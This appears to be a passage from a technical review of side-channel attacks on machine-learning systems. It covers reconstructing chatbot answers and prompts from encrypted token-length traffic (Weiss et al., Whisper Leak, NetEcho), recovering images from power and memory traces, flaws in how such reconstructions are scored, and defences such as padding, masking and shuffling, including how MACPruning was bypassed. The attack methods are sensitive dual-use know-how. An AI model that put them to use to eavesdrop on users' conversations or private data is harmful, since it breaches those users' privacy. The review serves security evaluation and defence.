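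Like the 2008 denoising autoencoder, T5 learns from damaged copies of clean examples. Unlike the autoencoder's input, T5's input has markers that show where the damage is, and T5 generates only the missing parts. It also outputs probabilities for the next token instead of an average, so when it is uncertain between two words, the text contains one of them rather than a blur of both. The result reads fluently whether or not it is right.

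A sequence of token lengths is like a text with every word replaced by its length. T5 was originally trained to fill gaps in text, but not text in this form, so Weiss and colleagues added symbols for the lengths to its vocabulary and trained it further on GPT-4 answers from about 570,000 conversations. Their experiments vary the text used in this further training but not the original gap-filling training, so they don't show how much it helped.

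The attack has four stages:

1. It cuts the sequence of lengths into segments of roughly one sentence. A token of length 1 is almost certainly a punctuation mark, which shows where to cut.
2. One T5 model reconstructs the first segment. Chatbots tend to open with stock phrases, so this segment gets a model of its own.
3. A second T5 model reconstructs each later segment, using its lengths and the reconstructed text of the segment before it.
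4. Each model produces several versions, and the attack keeps the one to which the model assigns the highest probability.

The models' output doesn't have to match the token lengths exactly. In one case the attack produced "language and" where the answer had "transferable", which broke the token pattern but kept the sentence grammatical.

### How much of the answer came back

Weiss and colleagues scored each reconstruction by how close its meaning was to the original, with 1 as a perfect match, and counted scores above 0.5 as successes. On 10,000 test answers, the attack succeeded for 54.5% of first segments, and 28.9% scored above 0.9. For whole answers, these figures fell to 38.0% and 5.5%, and only 0.27% matched the original exactly. The figures in the abstract, 29% of responses reconstructed accurately and the topic found for 55%, therefore apply to first segments.

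A score of 0.5 is a generous threshold. The attack turned "certain foods can help with mental focus and productivity" into "certain foods can help with weight loss and inflammation", which scored 0.53 and so counted as a success. It also replaced harm to "liver function" with harm to "sleep patterns" and scored 0.66. Both times it recovered the general subject and the stock phrasing but got the private detail wrong.

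The attack needed a model that had learned the chatbot's style. A model trained on ordinary web text instead of GPT-4's answers succeeded with only 5% of first segments. However, the style was similar enough across services that models trained on GPT-4's answers also worked on Microsoft's Copilot. In captured traffic from four OpenAI and Microsoft services, the success rate for first segments ranged from 17.7% to 53.0%. The lowest rate came from a service that sent tokens in pairs, which reveals only the combined length of each pair.

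### Recognising a topic

An eavesdropper may only want to know whether someone is discussing a forbidden subject, which is much easier than reconstructing the message because the answer is yes or no. Schneier, in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, quotes a study of an intermediate task, identifying which of 50 known prompts a user sent. The attack relied on speculative decoding, which produces easily predicted tokens in bursts. With the models' randomness set low, the attack identified the right prompt over 75% of the time, compared with 2% by chance.

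In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested topic recognition on 28 models from major providers. They had an LLM write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and sent each one 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained a classifier to recognise the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing, and held out 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

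Their main score summarises precision, the share of flagged conversations that concern the topic, and recall, the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing scores about 50%. The score was 71.2% for the most resistant model and at least 98% for 13 of the 28 models, although the text of the paper gives 17 instead of 13. The attack also worked on some services that group several tokens in each packet, where the text is harder to reconstruct.

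These results show that the classifier can recognise answers to many wordings of one question. But a topic covers many different questions, and McDonald and Bar Or didn't test whether the classifier would recognise others about money laundering, such as a request for advice from someone whose employer launders money.

Their most alarming figure is a projection that, if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic, an attacker could find 20% of these conversations without a false alarm for 17 models. The test set was too small to support this, since the projection's other figures imply that it contained only about 2,350 unrelated questions. One false alarm among them would correspond to more than four in 10,000 conversations, and precision would drop from 100% to about 4.5%. McDonald and Bar Or warn that the projection goes well beyond their test data, but the attack could still be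 useful for choosing whom to watch more closely.

### What providers changed, and what still leaks

After the 2024 attack, Cloudflare began adding random text of varying length to each streamed token, so packet sizes no longer reveal token lengths directly. McDonald and Bar Or notified the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or didn't reply. According to Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure cloud now include a field of random text in each piece of the answer, and Mistral added a similar one.

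On one Azure model, this padding lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure too small to be practical. That can be true despite the high score, because a classifier that does well when half the conversations are on the topic can still produce mostly false alarms when almost none are.

Many companies build chatbots on another provider's model, and their software may remove the provider's padding before sending the answer to the user token by token. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined seven common arrangements and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that providers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run themselves.

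NetEcho tries to recover the user's prompt as well as the answer. The attacker first uses the same application to collect conversations and their traffic. The attack then finds the conversations whose traffic is most similar to the victim's and gives them to a language model as examples. This model writes an answer, with a penalty for departing from the observed lengths, so its output follows the traffic more closely than T5's did. Another model generates prompts that could have led to that answer. The attacker sends these prompts to the application, keeps those whose traffic best matches the victim's, and repeats the process up to three times.

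Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 95% on medical and legal conversations, again counting a similarity of 50% as success. That threshold is far too low here, because the retrieved examples' similarity in meaning to the victim's answer already averaged about 0.85 before the attack had reconstructed anything.

Letter-by-letter similarity is more informative. For legal answers from a chatbot built on GPT-4o, it rose from 0.42 for the retrieved examples to 0.86 for the reconstructions, so the packet sizes contributed a lot. For medical answers from DeepSeek's API, which packs up to three tokens together, it rose only from 0.32 to 0.38. For legal prompts, which leave no direct trace in the answer's packets, it rose from 0.31 to about 0.45.

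## How much of a reconstruction comes from the victim's data?

The examples NetEcho retrieved resembled the victim's answers before the attack had reconstructed anything. Reconstructed pictures have the same problem, which is harder to notice because a sharp picture looks convincing. A generator trained on faces produces a face from any trace, even an empty one. That face can't contain information about the victim that the trace lacks, because of the data-processing limit.

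Researchers who reconstruct what people see from brain scans have already encountered the same problem. Like *CIPHERSTEAL*, their methods use one model to turn the measurement into a rough description of the picture and a generative model to turn that description into a realistic image. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) tested one such method after shuffling the values at each point in the brain across the test scans, which destroyed any link between a scan and its picture. When they generated five images per scan and kept the one closest to the real picture, as the method's developers had done, the results still looked convincing.

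The test pictures fell into only about 40 groups, such as giraffes or tennis. If the groups were equally common, five random guesses would include the right group 12% of the time, which is often enough to fill a figure with good examples. A real attacker couldn't pick out the good examples, because that requires comparing them with the original pictures.

### What the usual measures reward

Pixel error is the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction, or its square root. Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares small patches. For an original patch x and its reconstruction r, it is

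(2μₓμᵣ + c₁)(2σₓᵣ + c₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵣ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵣ² + c₂)],

where μ is the average brightness, σ² the variance, σₓᵣ the covariance between the patches, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. A perfect match scores 1.

Suppose the original shows fine stripes, with columns of pixels alternating between 100 and 200.

| Reconstruction | Root-mean-square pixel error | Structural similarity |
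|---|---|---|
| Flat grey, 150 everywhere | 50 | 0.02 |
| The same stripes, 50 levels brighter | 50 | 0.96 |
| The same stripes, moved by one pixel | 100 | −0.98 |

The grey patch and the brighter stripes have the same pixel error, but the stripes score much higher on structural similarity. The moved stripes score worst on both measures, although a person would hardly notice that they had moved.

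A perceptual distance, like the perceptual loss used in training, compares features instead of pixels, so it may tolerate both a small shift and invented texture of the right kind. Testing whether a classifier recognises the reconstruction checks only the class, and the classifier can be wrong even about that. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025) shows faces that a classifier confidently classified as the target person, although they lacked that person's identifying features. The attacks in that paper recover faces from a network's training data rather than its inputs, but the same scoring problem applies.

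*Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (2023) compared several measures with people's judgements of how much private information leaked from 14 networks. The rank correlations were 0.29 for structural similarity and 0.40 for LPIPS, a common perceptual distance. Ignoring ties, structural similarity ordered about 65% of pairs of networks the same way people did, and LPIPS about 70%, compared with 50% by chance. FID had the highest correlation, 0.56, but it compares the overall statistics of two sets of images and does not compare each reconstruction with its original. People's judgements may therefore partly reflect how realistic the pictures looked.

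Another common test asks whether a reconstruction is closer to its original than to one other picture. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures from brain activity, calculate how well a method does if it recovers only the category. With k equally common categories, its accuracy is

(1/k) · 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) · q,

where q is its accuracy when the other picture comes from a different category. If q is 1, the result is 75% for two categories and 95% for ten. An attack on handwritten digits could therefore score 95% without recovering anything about the victim's handwriting.

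### Why the most natural picture is not the most accurate

*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) defines realism by how closely the distribution of reconstructions matches the distribution of real pictures. An ideal judge shown one picture, equally likely to be real or reconstructed, can tell which it is with probability ½ + d/2, where d is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) builds on this approach and notes that earlier attempts to measure visual quality without an original for comparison had limited success.

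This definition of realism doesn't involve the victim's picture. As Blau and Michaeli point out, a method can achieve perfect realism by ignoring the observation and picking real pictures at random.

The earlier example, in which a Gaussian number x with variance 4 is observed as y with noise of variance 1, shows that a reconstruction's realism is a poor guide to its accuracy.

| Estimate | Same distribution as x? | Average squared error |
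|---|---|---|
| 0.8y, the posterior mean | No, its variance is only 3.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.894y | Yes | 0.84 |
| Random draw from the posterior | Yes | 1.60 |
| Random draw from the prior, ignoring y | Yes | 8.00 |

Even an ideal judge could not tell the last three kinds of estimate from real values, yet the largest error among them is almost ten times the smallest. Always estimating 0, without using y, would give an error of 4, half that of the random draw from the prior.

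Blau and Michaeli prove that a trade-off exists for any measure of error, including structural similarity and perceptual distances. Let P(D) be the smallest achievable difference between the distributions of reconstructions and real data when the average error is at most D. P(D) never increases as D grows, because a higher limit still allows every method that met the lower one. For the usual measures of difference, P(D) is also convex. If we choose at random between two methods, the average error is the weighted average of their errors, and the difference from the real distribution is at most the weighted average of their differences. The trade-off is therefore steepest for methods that are already very accurate, where a small further gain in accuracy can require a large loss of realism.

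Accuracy and realism don't always conflict. In the coin toss with a noisy trace, choosing the more probable of +1 and −1 minimises the number of wrong answers and also gives each value half the time. But if x could occasionally be 0, the most probable answer might never be 0, and the estimates would then have the wrong distribution.

A perfectly realistic reconstruction never needs more than double the smallest possible squared error, and the 0.894y row shows that it can need much less. Photographs seem to come closer to double. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 methods of enlarging photographs fourfold, and the most realistic had nearly 1.4 times the root-mean-square error of the most accurate, which is almost double the squared error. Under each of six measures of error, no method was both the most accurate and the most realistic. A method far from the best possible tradeoff can still improve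 on both, so a more realistic picture isn't always less accurate.

### Controls that separate recovery from invention

The most direct control is to run the finished attack on the wrong trace, meaning a real trace from a different input. Shuffling the original trace also removes the information, but it may leave the trace unlike any real one, and the attack might fail for that reason alone. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the generator, the number of samples and the random seeds fixed, and using wrong signals from both the same category and other categories.

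Let S be the average score with the victim's own trace, S₁ the score with a trace from another input of the same class, and S₀ the score with a trace from a different class. Then

S − S₀ = (S₁ − S₀) + (S − S₁).

The first bracket is what the attack gains from the class, and the second is what it gains from the individual input. If the three scores were 0.70, 0.65 and 0.40, the attack would score 0.40 even with a trace from the wrong class, gain 0.25 from the class, and gain only 0.05 from the individual input.

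Other controls test for particular ways of getting a good score without the victim's data:

- The average training image shows how much of the score comes from what all the pictures have in common, such as the position of the eyes in aligned face photos.
- The nearest training example shows whether the attack could have copied. A reconstruction that is no closer to the victim's picture than the best training picture is weak evidence of new detail.
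- People or classes absent from training make copying impossible, because no training picture has the right answer.
- Giving the generator the correct description of the original, instead of one estimated from the measurement, shows how much the generator itself loses.

Shirakawa and colleagues found that results that look good can fail these controls. For each test picture, they checked whether the description estimated from the scan was closer to the real picture than to any of the 8,859 training pictures. The descriptions that guided the diffusion models almost never were. When they removed one group of pictures from training, such as skiing, the method often assigned none of that group's scans to the right group. The comparison with one other picture still often came out above 50%, so it didn't reveal the failure. On another dataset, where people looked at simple geometric shapes, the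 text-guided methods produced realistic pictures that looked nothing like the shapes.

### What the power trace contributed to the colour photographs

In their attack on a shared FPGA, Etim and colleagues measured recovered and generated detail separately, which researchers rarely do. They obtained a 222×222-pixel picture from the trace, because a 3×3 kernel without padding removes a one-pixel border from a 224×224 image. They enlarged this picture to the size of the original photograph and, when the trace provided only greyscale, used a neural network to add colour.

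To measure how much enlargement degrades the images, they shrank each original to 222×222 pixels and enlarged it again, without using the side channel. The result is an approximate upper limit on the attack's reconstruction quality, although a network that guessed fine detail correctly could exceed it. The table gives averages over the five test photographs.

| Version of the picture | PSNR | Structural similarity |
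|---|---|---|
| Original, shrunk and enlarged | 28.25 dB | 0.781 |
| Greyscale picture from the trace | 14.25 dB | 0.417 |
| Greyscale picture with generated colour | 14.21 dB | 0.417 |
| Colour picture from separate channel traces | 14.77 dB | 0.426 |

Generated colour improved two of the five photographs, by up to 0.88 decibels, and worsened the other three, by up to 1.02. Those three had substantial colour, so correct colours would have helped them most. Separate channel traces improved the same three by about 0.4 to 1.2 decibels over the greyscale version, so these traces contained some real colour information.

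The comparison is fair only because every version is scored against the same colour original. Etim and colleagues also scored the greyscale pictures against greyscale originals, which is an easier test. One photograph scored 16.49 decibels against its greyscale original but 13.66 against the colour one. Comparing 16.49 with the score after recolouring would have made the colour network seem responsible for a loss that came from changing the reference image.

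Across all six versions of the attack, reconstructions averaged 14.40 decibels, which is 13.85 below the ceiling, and 0.420 for structural similarity, which is 0.361 below. Etim and colleagues conclude that resizing causes a non-trivial share of the error, and it does account for 38% of the shortfall from a perfect structural similarity score. The gap in decibels, however, means that the attack's squared error is typically about 24 times what resizing alone would cause. By that measure, almost all the error comes from the side channel and the processing that follows.

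The table would be more useful if it included a blank picture as a baseline. If a photograph's pixel values have a standard deviation of 49 out of 255, an ordinary value, a flat picture at its average brightness scores about 14.4 decibels. The PSNR is therefore weak evidence that the attack recovered anything. The visible shapes are better evidence, because the greyscale picture comes from the trace without a generator that could have added them.

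The measures also disagree about which attack went best. The fifth photograph had the lowest PSNR, 8.94 decibels, and the highest structural similarity, 0.604.

### How the main attacks fare

Wei and colleagues' line-buffer attack produced silhouettes using only a threshold, so they could not have come from training images. The attack also recovered a mammogram using a library of digits, which in effect tested it on a class absent from the library.

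The 2021 attack on media software has a test close to an empty-trace control. When a defence made the traces independent of the photo, face matching almost disappeared, so the generator's knowledge of faces explains very little of the original result.

*CIPHERSTEAL*'s zero-knowledge tests include people and classes absent from the attacker's data. Yuan and colleagues also reconstructed raccoons using ImageNet pictures, which they say include no raccoons. They suggest this worked because raccoons share features with dogs, such as fur and a tail. They give examples of these reconstructions but no score.

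The most informative control is the similarity test, in which the original must be picked out from 100 pictures of the same class. With real traces, the test succeeded for 51.2% of faces. By Fano's inequality, which links error rates to information, this requires at least 2.4 of the 6.6 bits needed to single out one picture, and those bits must have come from the trace. They don't necessarily identify the person, because face photos also differ in pose, hair and background.

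Yuan and colleagues report that gender, expression and the direction of the face also matched in their examples. They don't report a test with mismatched traces, which would show how often each feature matches by chance.

*PowerGAN* has the weakest controls of these attacks. Wang and colleagues report neither a mismatched-trace test nor a comparison with the average scan. Their network produced a plausible brain with a highlighted tumour region after only five passes through the training data, but it could have quickly learned either to extract information from the power maps or what brains look like.

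The nearest training example is the most important comparison here, because the researchers didn't split the scans by patient. Another useful test would be to run the network on a different patient's power maps. If the reconstructed tumour moved to where that patient's tumour is, its position would have to come from the maps.

### The right disease in the wrong patient

Suppose a hospital uses a network that distinguishes 14 chest diseases, and an attacker records the memory trace for one patient's X-ray. The reconstruction shows the right disease, but the ribs and heart are those of a typical training patient. The network gives it the same diagnosis as the original, so it is a success by the prediction consistency measure. If every reconstruction were like this, the similarity test would find the right X-ray no more often than chance.

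The privacy loss depends on what else the attacker knows. If an appointment list shows whose scan the hospital was processing, the attacker learns that patient's likely diagnosis, even though the reconstructed ribs are wrong. Without such a list, the attacker learns that someone has the disease but can't identify the patient from the reconstructed anatomy. The patient's actual scan remains private in either case.

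The diagnosis is also less certain than the sharp picture suggests. With real traces, *CIPHERSTEAL* reproduced the network's diagnosis in 52.2% of cases. If this rate is the same for every disease and the wrong answers are spread evenly over the other 13, a reconstruction that shows a particular disease raises its probability from 7% to 52% when all 14 are equally common. Under the same assumptions about errors, an equally convincing reconstruction of a rare disease raises its probability only from 1% to about 13%.

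With a face, the same kind of error could harm someone else. An attacker who recovers only the victim's approximate age, hair and expression may get a sharp portrait of a person who was never in front of the camera, and anyone who resembles the portrait could become a suspect.

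## Which defences work, and which does a learned attacker undo?

A perfect defence would make every reconstruction like that false portrait, convincing but unrelated to the victim. A defence is safest when it removes information about the input from the trace. If it only changes the form of that information, an attacker can run practice inputs through the defended system and retrain on the resulting traces. Security researchers therefore follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which assumes that the attacker knows everything about how a defence works except its secret keys and random numbers.

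### Adding noise

Suppose a secret bit changes a chip's power use by 1 unit, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. A single trace reveals almost nothing about the bit, but averaging 100 independent traces of the same secret cuts the standard deviation to 1, and averaging 10,000 cuts it to 0.1. Added noise therefore doesn't prevent an attack on a key or a weight, but it increases the number of traces the attacker needs. Doubling the noise's standard deviation quadruples that number.

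Sanjaya and colleagues describe a comparison of three defences built into a chip's power supply. The most effective was voltage noise injection, which adds random fluctuations to the supply. It increased the number of measurements an attacker needs by a factor of up to 37, which by the arithmetic above is like multiplying the noise by about six. Voltage regulators inside the chip scrambled an outside probe's measurements but were less effective against a sensor on the same chip, and extra capacitors helped only slightly. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, the main drawback of noise is the power it uses.

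Noise protects private inputs better than it protects keys, because an attacker can't average traces of an input that passes through the chip only once. But neighbouring pixels in a picture often have similar shades, so a network that has learned how they relate can recover the shade of a large area from one trace. If 100 neighbouring pixels have the same shade and each reading has an error of about 50 grey levels, their average has an error of about 5. For a detail of only four pixels, the error is still about 25.

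This fits *PowerGAN*, where the network recovered the brain's overall structure more reliably than its folds. The attacker trains on traces from the same hardware, so it can learn the noise's statistics. Wang and colleagues simulated the chip and tested noise only up to 20%, so their conclusion that the attack defeats conventional noise injection is too broad. Enough noise would eventually hide the tumour as well.

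AIAShield, a defence for AI accelerators on FPGAs, uses more carefully chosen noise. Its designers train a stand-in for the attacker's model and calculate which noise would mislead it, as Sanjaya and colleagues explain. During inference, small circuits called ring oscillators produce this noise by drawing extra power. Etim and colleagues expect such noise to be harder to learn than a fixed change to the input. However, it may not mislead a model trained on traces that contain it, so success against the stand-in is weak evidence of protection.

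### Delaying, shuffling and skipping operations

Random delays and shuffling change when an operation happens. Delays are a weaker defence than shuffling if they leave a recognisable mark. Wu and Picek's autoencoder learned to undo most of the effect of simulated delays.

Shuffling randomises the order of a layer's multiplications in every run. In a layer with 784 inputs, a given multiplication falls at a given moment in only about one run in 784, so its average signal there is 784 times weaker. An attacker who looks only at that moment needs 784², or about 615,000, times as many traces. If the attacker instead adds up the readings from all 784 moments, the sum always contains the full signal, while independent noise grows only by a factor of √784 = 28, so the attack needs 28² = 784 times as many traces.

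Shuffling separates a private image's pixel values from their positions. Even perfect readings would then give the attacker only a jumbled list of values, enough to tell a dark scan from a bright one but not to reconstruct it. But the chip has to generate and use the random order, and this can leak too. Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Beyond TVLA*, mention later work that had to protect this step separately. Shuffling also slows the network and uses more power.

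MACPruning, a 2025 defence for network weights, randomly skips some of the first layer's multiplications. The owner marks the pixels that matter most for accuracy. The chip always processes these and skips each of the others with a set probability, such as one half. Skipping shifts the later multiplications in time and hides from the attacker which products are in the running total. In theory, the number of traces needed to recover the weights then grows exponentially.

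Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026) bypassed this defence in *Double Strike*. They had to attack their own version of MACPruning because its designers hadn't released theirs. Their version branches to check whether a pixel is important and whether to skip it. Each outcome produces a power pattern with its own length and shape, so the attacker can label every step in a trace. The attacker then sets the skipped pixels to zero in the known inputs, extracts the trace segments for important pixels and joins them into new, aligned traces.

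The test used a microcontroller and a small network with five units in its first layer. With 50,000 traces, a standard attack recovered 34 of 35 weights from the unprotected network but only 3 of 25 important weights from the protected one. After the preprocessing, the same attack recovered 24 of the 25, missing only the weight it had also missed without protection. Casalino and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knew the earlier weights when attacking each new one, which makes the task easier, but they made this assumption in all three cases.

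Removing the branches might not make MACPruning secure. Casalino and colleagues argue, without testing it, that an attacker who can still tell executed multiplications from skipped ones can find the important pixels, because the chip never skips them. If the chip skips each unimportant pixel half the time, the chance that it processes a given unimportant pixel in all 20 of 20 runs is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. A few dozen correctly labelled traces would therefore be enough to identify the important pixels.

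This attack uses simple pattern matching and doesn't need a neural network. It targets weights, but the same weakness matters for private inputs. MACPruning always exposes the pixels the network relies on most and removes some of the others at random. The result is close to the damage that Vincent and colleagues' denoising autoencoder learned to repair in 2008.

### Substituting pixel values

Etim and colleagues tried to protect photographs by changing each pixel before the convolution. Their defence uses a fixed table that replaces each of the 256 pixel values with another whose Hamming weight is different. A budget of 30, 60 or 90 grey levels limits how far the value can move. Within that budget, the rule picks the value j that maximises

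|j − i| / |HW(j) − HW(i)|,

where i is the original value and HW is the Hamming weight. With a budget of 30, for example, the table replaces 100 with 130. The victim's network receives a pixel that is 30 levels brighter, while the attacker sees the Hamming weight change only from 3 to 2.

This rule works against the defender because it favours large changes to the brightness values that the victim's network needs and small changes to the Hamming weights that the attacker sees. Every pixel's Hamming weight changes by exactly one, while its brightness changes by an average of 29 levels at the smallest budget and 87.5 at the largest.

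The defence looked effective in a small hardware test on six high-contrast photographs. Seven trained versions of the attacker's classifiers made 16 correct identifications out of a possible 42 without the defence, and 6 with the defence at a budget of 30. Etim and colleagues then tested it in software on 50,000 images. The table shows how often each classifier's first guess was right. The attacker's classifiers work from exact Hamming weights, and the last column shows their accuracy after three more training passes on images that include the defence.

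| Classifier | Victim, no defence | Victim, budget 30 | Victim, budget 90 | Attacker, no defence | Attacker, budget 90 | Attacker, budget 90, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 72.4% | 28.5% | 2.4% | 63.6% | 52.9% | 54.7% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 55.3% | 5.8% | 68.2% | 58.8% | 62.0% |
| MobileNet V3 | 74.1% | 43.4% | 14.4% | 58.6% | 48.4% | 54.1% |
| Vision Transformer | 79.7% | 67.6% | 23.5% | 59.3% | 45.5% | 56.5% |
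| ConvNeXt Large | 84.1% | 73.2% | 49.8% | 74.2% | 66.6% | 71.5% |

At the largest budget, the victim's classifiers became much less accurate than the attacker's, even before the attacker retrained. Retraining then brought the attacker's classifiers to within 2.7 to 8.9 percentage points of their accuracy without the defence. At a budget of 30, the defence barely affected the attacker even before retraining. For example, the VGG-19 attacker's accuracy fell from 63.6% to 60.6%.

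The retraining was short, and at the two smaller budgets it slightly reduced the accuracy of two of the attacker's classifiers. An attacker could keep the original classifier in those cases or train for longer, so these figures are a minimum for the attacker's accuracy. The victim might also recover much of its lost accuracy by retraining on substituted images too, but Etim and colleagues report no such test. The large test used perfect Hamming weights. The defence lowers the contrast of what the attacker sees, which could matter more with a noisy sensor, as in the hardware test.

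A better rule would change the Hamming weight a lot and the brightness little, for instance by replacing 128 with 127. Etim and colleagues calculate that, at a budget of 30, such a rule would change the Hamming weight by 3.5 on average and the brightness by 15.6 levels. They haven't tested it, and like the earlier rule it uses a fixed table, so an attacker who knows the table can produce any number of examples to practise decoding it. They suggest drawing a new random substitution for every image instead, but the victim's network would then have to tolerate those random changes.

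### Splitting a secret into shares

Masking, the defence on ASCAD's chip, splits each secret value into random shares and computes on those. To mask a bit s, the chip draws a random bit r and stores r and s ⊕ r, where ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. The two shares are (0, 0) or (1, 1) if s is 0, and (0, 1) or (1, 0) if s is 1. Each share is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever s is, so an attacker who sees only one share learns nothing about s, even if they know exactly how the defence works.

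An attacker who measures both shares can combine them. Suppose each reading equals the share plus noise of variance σ². The attacker subtracts ½ from each reading and multiplies the results. Without noise, the product is +¼ if s is 0 and −¼ if s is 1. With noise, the product's variance is

σ²/2 + σ⁴.

The second term comes from multiplying one reading's noise by the other's, and it dominates when the noise is strong. Without masking, the two possible readings are 1 unit apart and the variance is σ². Recovering the masked bit with the same reliability therefore takes 2 + 4σ² times as many traces.

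| Noise (standard deviation) | One trace, unmasked | One trace, masked | Traces for 99.9% accuracy, unmasked | Traces for 99.9% accuracy, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.1% | 57.3% | 36 | 216 |
| 3 | 56.6% | 50.9% | 324 | about 12,300 |
| 10 | 52.0% | 50.1% | 3,600 | about 1,450,000 |

The one-trace columns show how often the attacker guesses the bit correctly, compared with 50% by chance. Masking needs noise to work well. If the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.25, an attacker with one trace identifies the unmasked bit 97.7% of the time and the masked bit 95.5% of the time.

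Denoising therefore helps more against a masked chip, in principle. Halving the noise from 10 to 5 cuts the number of traces needed to a quarter without masking and to about a sixteenth with it. But the denoiser has to preserve each share. If an attacker trains it on averages of many runs with the same secret, the target for each share is ½ whatever the secret is, so the network learns to erase the values the attacker needs to combine.

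More shares make the attack harder still. Sanjaya and colleagues state the general rule that d + 1 shares resist attacks that combine up to d readings. This holds only if the chip keeps the shares apart. If it overwrites r with s ⊕ r in the same register, the number of bits that flip is

r ⊕ (s ⊕ r) = s,

and a single reading of the power reveals the secret. Processors can mix operations in ways that the program doesn't show. In the *Double Strike* experiments, the microcontroller sometimes leaked a weight while it was processing the next one.

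A neural network can learn to combine the shares of a masked secret from examples labelled only with that secret. Attackers have trained networks on traces from ASCAD's masked chip and found its key, so masking sometimes fails against informed attackers who retrain. A private input that is processed only once is harder to recover, as the one-trace columns show.

Most of a neural network's arithmetic is easy to mask. To multiply a pixel of 200 by a public weight of 3, the chip can split the pixel into two shares, 77 and 123, and multiply each by 3 to get 231 and 369, which add up to 600. This doubles the number of multiplications. If the weight is secret too, the chip must multiply every share of the weight by every share of the pixel, which takes four products with two shares each and nine with three. Casalino and colleagues therefore describe the overhead as quadratic.

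ReLU is harder because it depends on the sign of the original number. Suppose the chip has split −5 into two shares, 100 and −105. The correct output is 0, but applying ReLU to each share gives 100 and 0, which add up to 100. The chip therefore needs a longer calculation that finds the sign without recombining the shares.

Casalino and colleagues cite several masked networks, including a 2022 accelerator from the *Leaky Nets* group that protects both inputs and weights with a threshold implementation. This form of masking is designed to stay secure even when signals inside a circuit arrive at slightly different times. Masking mainly protects against power and electromagnetic measurements. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, it takes extra time and a moderate amount of power.

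### Making every run take the same time

Constant-time code removes timing differences. The microcontrollers in *Leaky Nets* leaked through timing because they handled floating-point numbers in software, and multiplication took longer for some values than for others. The defence stores all the weights in a layer on the same scale, so the chip can multiply them like whole numbers. For example, it stores 1.75 × 2⁰, −1.32 × 2⁻¹ and 1 × 2⁻² as 1.75, −0.66 and 0.25.

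This roughly doubled the time for one multiplication on an 8-bit processor, but additions became simpler. A series of 25 multiplications and additions took 8,541 clock cycles instead of 6,828, an increase of 25%. On a 32-bit ARM processor, the same series took 2,258 cycles instead of 8,406. The weights also needed a quarter less memory.

The defence replaces ReLU's test for negative numbers with a formula. For an 8-bit number a, it computes

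output = (NOT (a >> 7)) AND a.

The shift a >> 7 copies the sign bit of a into all eight positions, and NOT then flips each bit. If a is positive, the result is 11111111, and ANDing it with a leaves a unchanged. If a is negative, the result is 00000000, so the output is 0. The processor performs the same steps in both cases.

Another leak came from dividing each pixel by 255 before the first layer. The steps in the division depended on the pixel's value, so an attacker could read the pixel from the power trace. Dividing the first layer's weights by 255 in advance gives the same result and removes this leak without adding computation during inference.

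Retraining the attacker can't defeat a constant running time, because every input then takes the same time. Power consumption still leaks information, though. The intermediate value in the new ReLU has either eight ones or none, the largest possible difference in Hamming weight for a byte. *Leaky Nets* reports that positive and negative inputs had distinguishable power traces after little more than 25 measurements. A statistical power attack on the new multiplication also recovered the sign and size of a weight.

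### Fresh and hidden ciphertexts

Constant-time code doesn't stop *CIPHERSTEAL* either, because equal contents at the same address still produce equal ciphertexts. One standard remedy is to make each block's ciphertext depend on the block before it, but Yuan and colleagues point out that the processor needs to access blocks independently. Another is to use a fresh number for every write, but storing an 8-byte counter for every 16-byte block would add 32 gigabytes to a virtual machine with 64 gigabytes of memory.

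A program can also provide its own counters by storing 8 bytes of data and an 8-byte counter in each block, which doubles the memory it needs. Every write then changes the ciphertext. In the earlier ReLU example, the attacker would record 1, 1, 1, 1 instead of 0, 1, 1, 0. Any other picture would give the same record, so the attacker learns nothing from these changes. This works only if the counters never repeat. It doesn't hide which addresses the program uses, so it wouldn't stop an attack like *SparSEEty*, which watches for weights that the software skips.

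A defence with less overhead is to fill the memory with random values before each write, so that a new zero never directly replaces an old one. But an attacker who keeps ciphertexts from earlier runs can compare the new zero's ciphertext with that of an earlier zero. The two match because the encryption doesn't depend on what was written in between.

The hardware can instead stop the host's software from reading the encrypted memory. This needs no counters and removes the easiest way to record the writes. But Yuan and colleagues' attacker can also tap the wires between the processor and the memory, and blocking software access doesn't prevent that.

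### Padding and batching chatbot traffic

Packet padding can also be random or constant. Suppose a chatbot service adds between 0 and 31 characters to each packet, with every number equally likely. The padding has a standard deviation of 9.2 characters, which is enough to hide the length of a typical token. But over an answer of 400 packets, the average padding has a standard deviation of only 9.2/√400 = 0.46 characters. An eavesdropper who knows the rule can subtract the expected padding of 15.5 characters and find the average token length to within about half a character.

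This may partly explain why random padding on one Azure model lowered the topic classifier's score only slightly. A topic affects the whole answer, so a classifier can combine weak clues from hundreds of packets. Reconstructing the text requires individual token lengths, which random padding hides much better. A better attack may exist, so the measured score is a lower bound on what an eavesdropper could achieve.

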